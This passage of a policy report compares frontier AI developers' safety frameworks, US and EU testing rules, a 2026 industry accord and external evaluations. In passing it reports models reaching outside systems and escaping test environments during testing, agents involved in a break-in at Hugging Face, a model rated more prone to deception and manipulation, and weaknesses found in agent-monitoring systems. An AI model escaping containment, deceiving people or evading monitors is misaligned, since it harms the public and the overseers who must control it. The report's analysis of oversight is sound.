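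In this case the threshold led OpenAI to apply safeguards even though the test results were uncertain. A precautionary rule should work this way, since waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. An internal group of safety staff advises on such decisions, the company's leaders make them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The framework doesn't specify what share of attacks the safeguards must stop, so an outsider couldn't challenge the decision by showing that the safeguards missed a required figure.

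The other companies use similar thresholds under different names. The table describes the main version of each framework from 2025 or 2026.

| Framework | Main risks | What happens at a threshold | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the model, automated research | The company applies safeguards and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable | Dropped a promise to pause; added regular Risk Reports |
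| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Dropped persuasion; added a clause about rivals |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | CBRN weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | The company must make a written case that the risk is acceptable before release | Added manipulation; extended some reviews to internal use |
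| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | High: no release. Critical: development stops | A successor of April 2026 also covers loss of control |

Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation in the same year that OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU because it signed the Code.

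Anthropic made the most significant change. In its original 2023 policy, it promised to pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safeguards. Version 3 drops the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Instead, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. Readers can now learn more about how Anthropic weighs the risks, but they no longer have a fixed rule to hold it to.

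All four companies now let their rivals' behaviour affect their promises in some way. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but it must first announce the change and must still protect its model better than the rival does. Google DeepMind notes that some of its measures will bring their full benefit only if other companies adopt them. Meta's 2025 thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that added nothing to what people could already download would not reach the thresholds.

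A good argument for such clauses is that a company prevents little harm by withholding detailed help with a cyberattack if anyone can already get the same help from another company's model. But exceptions can build on one another. One company might relax its filters because a rival has none, and a third could then cite both. Promises that depend on what competitors do are therefore weakest under intense competition, when the public most needs them.

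### Testing agreements with the US government

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements, and the department said the two older ones had been renegotiated, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after release and do related research.

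Trump added a second route on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests for such abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

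Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a company plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 15 March, officials could get it as early as 30 January, 44 days before the public. But the order sets no minimum, so the company could also comply by handing the model over on 27 February. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to EY's *Executive order on “Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security”*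 (2026).

The order's threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

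### A framework the public can't read

On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies at the White House. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish the framework. Only companies that might take part would know the details.

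Public details of the framework come from people familiar with the talks. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but one source said it defines neither term clearly. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. The government would keep a submitted model in a high-security environment and log who used it, and the company's employees would have limited access during the review.

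If that last detail is accurate, the framework would address a gap in most other rules. The EU and the American states let a company use a new model internally while still testing it. Limiting staff access for up to 30 days would reduce the chance that an agent escapes before anyone outside the company has examined it. The limit would also be expensive for a company that relies on its newest model to write code, which might discourage the company from volunteering.

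Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. The exclusion also covers Chinese models that anyone can download, some of which are nearly as capable as the best American models.

Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump in September to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation and others, 2026). They included groups that rarely agree on regulation, such as the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market groups Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute. The organisations accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that it should disclose the standards, requirements and procedures, partly because sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those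 companies.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train its model on them and a foreign government could learn what American officials worry about. These reasons don't explain why the public can't know how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how a company can contest it.

### Is the federal scheme voluntary in practice?

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Americans also lost access. Anthropic worked with the government to strengthen the models' security, and the models became available again on 1 July.

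OpenAI was due to launch GPT-5.6 in the meantime, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, says that the federal government had vetted the partners. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". It released the model generally on 9 July, after Axios reported that the administration had approved the launch.

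The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing because the government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI may have agreed to the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The article doesn't rule out that the action against Mythos was justified. It mainly objects that a president could use a secret process to reward friends and punish critics, for instance by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

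*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), by the same author for the legal publication Lawfare, develops that article's argument. It lists what outsiders still didn't know in mid-October, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which depends on companies' willingness to give it access.

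Critics on the right reached a similar conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an approval process that was voluntary in name only, and cited the events of June as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the result could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed a lack of preparation and experts for an opaque, "almost vibes-based" system.

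An article in Just Security, a law and policy site, makes the opposing argument that the government could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing through this order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it. Courts would quickly stop officials who tried to enforce such a system without a statute. By this reading, a company can decline to submit its model and still release it.

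This argument is probably right about the order, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Export controls rest on a separate law, and the order's provision against creating a licence doesn't restrict them. A company that declined a review would still have to consider whether the Commerce Department might block its model by other means.

Anthropic faced a binding legal restriction, so its case shows that the government can remove a model from the market. OpenAI agreed to a request, which suggests that such requests now influence developers. But both events took place before officials had finished the framework, so neither shows how it works. The clearest test would be a company that refused a review and released a powerful model without consequences, and there is no public example of that.

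Some critics want to make the reviews openly compulsory. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, in *Just Security*) praised the order for building the basis of a workable system but criticised it for leaving participation optional. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with published reasons and a right to go to court. Such a system could protect companies better than the present voluntary one, because they would know the criteria and could appeal.

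### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, each company should establish four layers of control:

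1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should ensure that models don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

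The structure resembles how banks manage financial risk, where the people who take risks, the people who check them and the auditors report separately. Its main strength is that the board can hear bad news from several sources. If the team that runs the controls played down an agent's escape, the internal checkers or the auditor could still report it.

The accord covers training as well as release. That matters because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed over the summer that models had reached outside systems during testing. Lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

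However, none of the four layers sends results to the public or to a regulator. If an auditor found that a company's controls had failed, the board could decide not to disclose it. The accord also doesn't specify which tests to run or what level of risk is too high.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. A company that broke the accord might face bad publicity and the president's anger. If the company had repeated the promise in a framework it published under California's law, the state could also sue.

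### The task force and its deadlines

A group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. Its charter, adopted on 15 October 2026, gives it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). One of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

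The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | A staff team that monitors the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| 31 December 2026 | A publicly announced plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
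| 31 January 2027 | Its own minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 (a target only) | A meeting at which independent board members check its compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The deadlines do make it easier to check whether a company has acted. In January, for example, a reporter can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

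But the deadlines do little to ensure the quality of the audits. There is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract on 30 December with an accounting firm hired only to confirm that the safety team existed. The auditor would also start work a month before the company had to have minimum standards in place, so at first it might have little to audit against. The promise about the board meeting is weaker still, because the companies commit only to aim for it.

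### The case for a voluntary start

Speed is the strongest argument for the accord. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. Illinois is the only state with a law requiring independent audits, and that requirement doesn't begin until 2028. If the auditors do serious work in early 2027, the accord will have produced outside checks at least a year before any American law does.

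Supporters also point to the developers' expertise. Trump told reporters that the models are very complex and that it is hard for outsiders to "get into" them. The people who understand a new model best usually work for the company that trained it, and a rule written without them could require the wrong tests. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and develop shared standards, which could spread good methods among them. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, says the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

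Companies' expertise is a better reason to consult them than to let them decide. Airlines and drug makers know their products best too, but regulators set their safety requirements. Rules can also let companies choose the tests, as the EU Code does.

Trump also argued that the companies will police themselves and one another because their survival is at stake if something goes wrong, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). He is partly right, since Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus about unpredictable legal claims, and OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. But a company can lose only what it owns, and a biological attack could do far more damage than that, so even a company that fully understood its own financial risk would have too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

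Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, is sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing, and cites the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center believes that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race will reduce the harm to the public. Some critics also object to the accord's broad language. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what it requires, or had promised to do it. The accord adds least for a company that already has a safety team and outside evaluators.

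Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the accord as "a start". According to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

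Several laws now require the frameworks that companies first promised in the Seoul pledge. The accord could likewise help legislators turn voluntary practices into legal duties. By early 2027, Congress should be able to see how six companies define their controls and what they ask of their auditors, if the companies disclose it. Legislation faces political obstacles, however, because Trump has promised not to support new restrictions on AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced the accord with him, says that consensus on legislation has been "elusive".

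## How do the legal duties compare with the promises and with what developers do?

The EU's rules require the most testing and give officials the most detailed evidence. The American state laws mainly hold companies to their own published promises, and the September 2026 accord calls for internal controls but no public test results. The leading American developers publish much more about their tests than the state laws require, while several other companies publish almost nothing. This split is older than the laws, so it is hard to tell how much difference the laws have made.

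The EU column below describes what the Code of Practice asks of its signatories.

| Duty | EU | US state laws | Company frameworks | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Four compulsory risks, plus others the developer identifies | Risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Mainly weapons, hacking and AI that improves AI | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended access to other systems |
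| Testing before release | Full assessment that meets quality standards | Whatever the company's framework promises | Tests and thresholds that the company chooses | Controls that monitor capabilities and alignment, with no named tests |
| Retesting | Light tests at planned points; full assessment after important changes | No fixed schedule for tests | Varies by company | Monitoring during training and use, with no schedule |
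| Internal use | Mostly indirect, through security duties and a forecast of future models | Confidential risk summaries, every three months by default | Some companies review it | Controls also apply during training |
| Publication | Summaries, only where necessary | Framework, and a summary of assessments with each new model | Framework and usually a system card | A dated plan for safety controls |
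| Report to government | Full framework and Model Report | Summaries of risk from internal use | No general duty | No general duty |
| Incident report | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | No common deadline | No deadline |
| Consequence of breach | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or limits on sale | Fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | The company decides, unless a law applies | No stated penalty |

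### The largest differences

The public learns more from the best voluntary reports than from anything the EU requires companies to publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, records what OpenAI disclosed about its model GPT-5.5. The biology tests alone included 350 virology questions from a private set and 52 laboratory protocols, with 12 PhD scientists' scores on the protocols for comparison. The AI Office should receive even more detail, but in confidence.

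Outside researchers can criticise a public system card, and other companies can copy its methods. But companies don't have to keep publishing cards this long. If OpenAI cut its next card to a summary of a few pages, it could still comply with the state laws.

Some companies also pay outsiders to find weaknesses in their safeguards, though none of the laws requires them to. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five forbidden biology questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions. xAI's programme covers ordinary security flaws but not the model's behaviour.

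The EU goes furthest in setting standards for the tests themselves, and it covers risks that companies might leave out, such as manipulation. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of manipulation tests in the public reports on GPT-5.5 or Meta's Muse Spark. Google DeepMind did test for manipulation, by measuring whether conversations with its Gemini model changed people's beliefs. Meta hasn't signed the Code. OpenAI has, so OpenAI must assess manipulation, but it may have described any such tests in a confidential Model Report. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept its results private or didn't run the tests.

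The state laws are stricter than the EU's rules on companies' internal use of their models, because they require regular reports. Companies differ in when they have outsiders test their models. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company, whereas Meta's outside tests came before such use. If a model might escape or sabotage research, testing it after staff have started using it leaves the company exposed during the riskiest weeks.

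The accord is weakest on the consequences for breaking it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

Legal consequences can also have a drawback, since they give companies a reason to promise less. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. California's law is probably not the main cause, because OpenAI added its clause about rivals in April 2025, before the law passed, and Anthropic blamed competition. But the law may have contributed to Anthropic's change, which came in February 2026, a month after the law took effect.

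Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly from the same findings that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a lasting replacement. That is a fair reading of the pause promises, but it fits testing less well because some companies' reports became more detailed over the same period.

### How new were the EU's demands?

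In 2025, before the Code was final, Stelling, Yang and colleagues examined how many of its measures companies already followed or had promised to follow. For *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, they searched more than a dozen companies' public documents, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages that matched the safety and security part of the third draft.

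For most measures, the paper identifies relevant passages from at least five companies. Several developers had already described something similar, which weakens the complaint that the EU invented its requirements from nothing. But five companies out of more than a dozen is a minority, and the remaining measures had less precedent, so this doesn't show that the measures were normal across the industry.

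The study also compares only what the documents say, not what companies do. Suppose the Code requires a company to test its safeguards against skilled attackers, and the company's framework says "we will red-team our safeguards". The passage would match whether the company ran a month of expert attacks or an afternoon of simple prompts. The researchers warn that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance.

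### Scores against the pledges

Another 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues covered 16 companies, the original seven and those that joined later. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave credit for behaviour that a company had publicly disclosed.

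OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That result also shows the method's main weakness. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score the same as a company with no security. A zero therefore means that no public evidence was found. A zero is much more damning for red-teaming reports, because the companies promised to publish them and keeping them private breaks that promise.

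*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria from risk management in other safety-critical industries to score 12 of the frameworks that followed the Seoul pledge. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks had no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no clear capability level at which development would pause.

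The pledge commits companies to much less than the 65 criteria cover, so these low scores don't mean that companies broke it. A company could publish thresholds, explain how it would stay below them, and still get a poor grade. The study is more useful for showing how much freedom the pledge left companies.

The clearest breaches are by companies that published no framework. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) both signed the Seoul pledge, which called for them to publish one by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so 16 months later. Mistral has also signed the EU Code, so it may have sent the AI Office a framework that the public can't see. That could satisfy the Code if its model is above the threshold, but it wouldn't satisfy the pledge.

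### The AI Safety Index

The institute's July 2026 index has the broadest recent evidence on testing and reporting. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mainly from public documents. They also surveyed the nine companies, and five answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, although not every expert graded every area. The experts used fixed standards, so every company could in principle have earned an A.

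| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Signed the EU safety chapter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | No |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | F | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) | F | No |
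| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D- | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | Yes |

The earlier grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

**External testing.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported that outsiders had tested their flagship models before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests, and the institute found no public mention of any from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave an outside tester was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 working days. The Code's example is 20 working days.

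**Elicitation.** The same four companies described how they tried to bring out their models' full ability. Meta, for example, gave its model a full set of security tools and reported results for up to 30 tries at each hacking challenge in one benchmark. xAI said only that it had tested a version without safeguards. The institute found no description for the other four companies.

**Incident reporting.** The index has an indicator for reporting serious incidents to governments, but the experts graded each company on all ten information-sharing indicators together. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, and no other company did better than a D+. These grades can't show which companies report incidents promptly, because they also cover matters such as lobbying and whether a company publishes its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model).

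None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model helps people cause harm, and none had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations.

### How far to trust the grades

The index has the same basic problem as the earlier studies. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just says little about what it does.

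Companies can also use the survey to reveal good practice they haven't published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded. xAI had answered in the past but didn't this time, which may explain part of its fall.

The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that statement and still test its models carefully. The experts could give such indicators little weight, but readers can't check whether they did because individual grades are confidential.

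Tests of the models themselves partly support the index's ranking. Emmerson and colleagues ran public safety benchmarks on 18 models and, like the index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, and DeepSeek and Mistral last. This agreement makes it less likely that high index scores merely reflect good writing. But xAI came third on the benchmarks and seventh in the index, while Meta came seventh on the benchmarks and fourth in the index.

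Both results for xAI could be right, since its models may refuse harmful requests fairly often even though the company explains little about its testing. Meta may describe its tests well and still release models that respond badly to harmful requests. The benchmarks also have weaknesses, including uneven coverage of the four EU risks, and the researchers say the benchmarks don't measure legal compliance.

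### Published scores without the settings

Companies that publish many results often leave out how they got them. The study by Reuel and colleagues, which found basic details missing from nearly all published benchmark results, also compared developers with outside evaluators who had reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied 0.0%.

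Developers ran the tests and know these settings, so they could publish them with little effort. The gap may be smaller than it appears, though. The study uses a database to which 30 organisations contributed results, and a setting could appear deep in a system card without reaching the database. Developers may also document dangerous-capability tests more carefully than routine mathematics tests. Even so, the gap matters, because the summaries that the state laws require don't have to include such settings.

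### Two late reports and a thin one

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until 16 April. The first version was short, and critics complained that it included too little information about dangerous capabilities. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested and red-teamed the model, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

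In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by outside testers.

Google's reply has some merit, because the pledge didn't set a deadline for reporting on each model. But labelling a model "experimental" doesn't change the risk if anyone can use it. California's law now makes this defence harder to use, because it requires developers to report on a new frontier model when they release it, whatever they call the release.

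xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card on 20 August, six weeks later. An adviser to the company said in the meantime that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but users couldn't see the results.

xAI published the card for its successor, Grok 4.1, with the model in November. It covered biology, chemistry and hacking in only about two pages, whereas Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to well over 100 pages in total. The Future of Life Institute found no assigned risk level in xAI's card, no results on whether the model could automate AI research, and no details of outside testing. To its credit, xAI disclosed in the card that Grok 4.1 was more prone to deception and manipulation than its predecessor, but it didn't explain there why it considered the increase acceptable, as it would have to in an EU Model Report.

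Grok 4.1 performed about as well as other frontier models on several of these tests, so xAI had much the same reasons to investigate as its rivals. Two pages could be enough for a weak model, and a long report isn't always a good one.

### Did the laws change practice?

The EU duties and California's law both took effect between July 2025 and July 2026, but a simple comparison of grades gives little sign that they improved developers' practices. The average for the seven companies in both the July 2025 and July 2026 indexes rose from 1.40 to 1.47, on a scale where 4 is an A.

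The four EU Code signatories in both indexes fell by 0.03 on average, while the three other companies rose by 0.21. The fall comes entirely from xAI, and without it the signatories gained 0.15. If signing the Code improved practice, signatories should have gained more than other companies. But with so few companies, one company's bad year can change the result much, so this comparison doesn't show whether the Code worked or failed.

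The scores are also a poor measure of the law's effect. The 2026 index counts signing the Code as an indicator, so a company could gain credit without changing any of its tests. The institute also changed its indicators and some of its experts between the two editions.

Specific practices are more informative than overall grades, and they moved in both directions:

- **Elicitation improved at Meta.** The institute's earlier comparison of 2025 models found nothing from Meta on this subject. For Muse Spark, Meta described several methods.
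- **Frameworks covered more risks.** Google DeepMind added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the EU made it a compulsory risk for signatories. Meta added loss of control in 2026.
- **Trials with people became rarer.** Anthropic ran two controlled trials of biological help for Claude Opus 4.6 but reported none for Opus 4.7, although the Code names such trials as a suitable method.

Google DeepMind's change is the one most likely to have resulted from the Code, because the timing and subject both match, but the company had researched manipulation for years and might have added it anyway. Meta's improvement is harder to credit to the EU, since Meta refused to sign the Code. California's law could have contributed, but the institute's reviewers connected Meta's new attitude to risk with a change of leadership.

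All five companies in the index with a published framework had one before January 2026, so the existence of these frameworks can't be an effect of California's law. The law may still stop the companies from withdrawing a framework or letting it go out of date, but a before-and-after comparison wouldn't detect this, because they would have a current framework at both points.

The models also became much better at hacking between the two indexes, which gave developers a reason to test more even without a new law. Lawsuits and press coverage added to the pressure, and companies may have learned what the institute rewards. But faster releases left less time for long trials.

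The index also came too early to show the effect of enforcement. Its evidence ends two months before the Commission could impose fines, and before the public learned of the summer's escapes from test environments. The card for xAI's model dates from before California's law took effect.

A dispute from February 2026 gives a better idea of what that law can change. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with High hacking ability, and that the company had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests showed no such ability. It said it was confident that it had complied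 with the law.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a court could now have to decide what an unclear sentence in its framework promised. That gives the company a good reason to clarify the promise or weaken it.

The timing of reports would provide a more direct test. For models released since the start of 2024, researchers could record how long each company took to publish a report after release, then compare the delays before and after January 2026, both for companies that California's law covers and for those it doesn't. If delays like those for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 disappeared only among the covered companies, the law would be a likely cause. This would measure only punctuality, so researchers would have to read the reports to find out whether the testing had improved.

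## Who checks a developer's own results?

Outsiders usually check a developer's results only when the developer invites them. The two main exceptions are the EU's Code of Practice, which normally requires companies that sign it to have external evaluators test their models, and a yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, under agreements with the developers.

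### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

A developer chooses the tests, holds most of the evidence and earns money from releasing the model, so it can reach a convenient result without lying. Suppose its framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking challenges. Its staff try four methods of bringing out the model's ability and get scores of 41%, 44%, 47% and 53%. If they decide the fourth method gave the model unrealistic help, they can report 47% and release the model without the safeguards. They may be right, but someone with nothing to gain from the release might have decided differently.

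Publishing more information would only partly help. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details confidential, and that interpreting those details takes expertise. They see the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a company certify too much of its own work under commercial pressure.

### External evaluators under the EU Code

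Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's Code requires signatories to have both their own staff and independent evaluators test a model. The duty applies to each systemic risk, so a company that hires outside biologists to test for weapons risks still needs an independent evaluator to test for hacking. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and keep information secure. They must also agree to protect any confidential business information they need.

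A company doesn't need an external evaluator if its model is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The same comparison can excuse it from six-month updates. The reference model can be one the company has already fully assessed and reported on, or one that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In the second case, outsiders may never have tested either model.

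The Code also exempts a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. It must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. Such a call followed by four weeks of testing takes at least eight weeks, so a company that starts looking a month before release is unlikely to finish in time. The company also makes the first judgement about who is qualified, so it could reject a demanding evaluator.

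External evaluators should get the same quality of access as the company's own testers, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and to relevant information about the training data. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission, because it could train its next model on the questions and make the test useless.

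Evaluators have usually had much less access than this. When Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any customer has, and companies set the terms for the rest in confidential contracts. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers working without a company's invitation also risk losing their access or receiving legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

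### Three weeks inside Anthropic

In March 2026, a staff member from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several weaknesses that the company hadn't known about. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, meaning that an outsider received access similar to an employee's.

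This is good evidence that outside checks can find problems that a careful developer misses. But one person spent three weeks examining only part of the monitoring, so we can't tell from this how many weaknesses remain. The review also doesn't replace the tests in Appendix 3.5, because METR assessed the company's defences, not whether a model could help with, for example, a biological weapon.

A later assessment at OpenAI was more limited. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at the company investigating how its agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

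In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Under their proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that merely make it look bad. If the developer failed to fix a serious problem, the evaluators could take the matter to its board.

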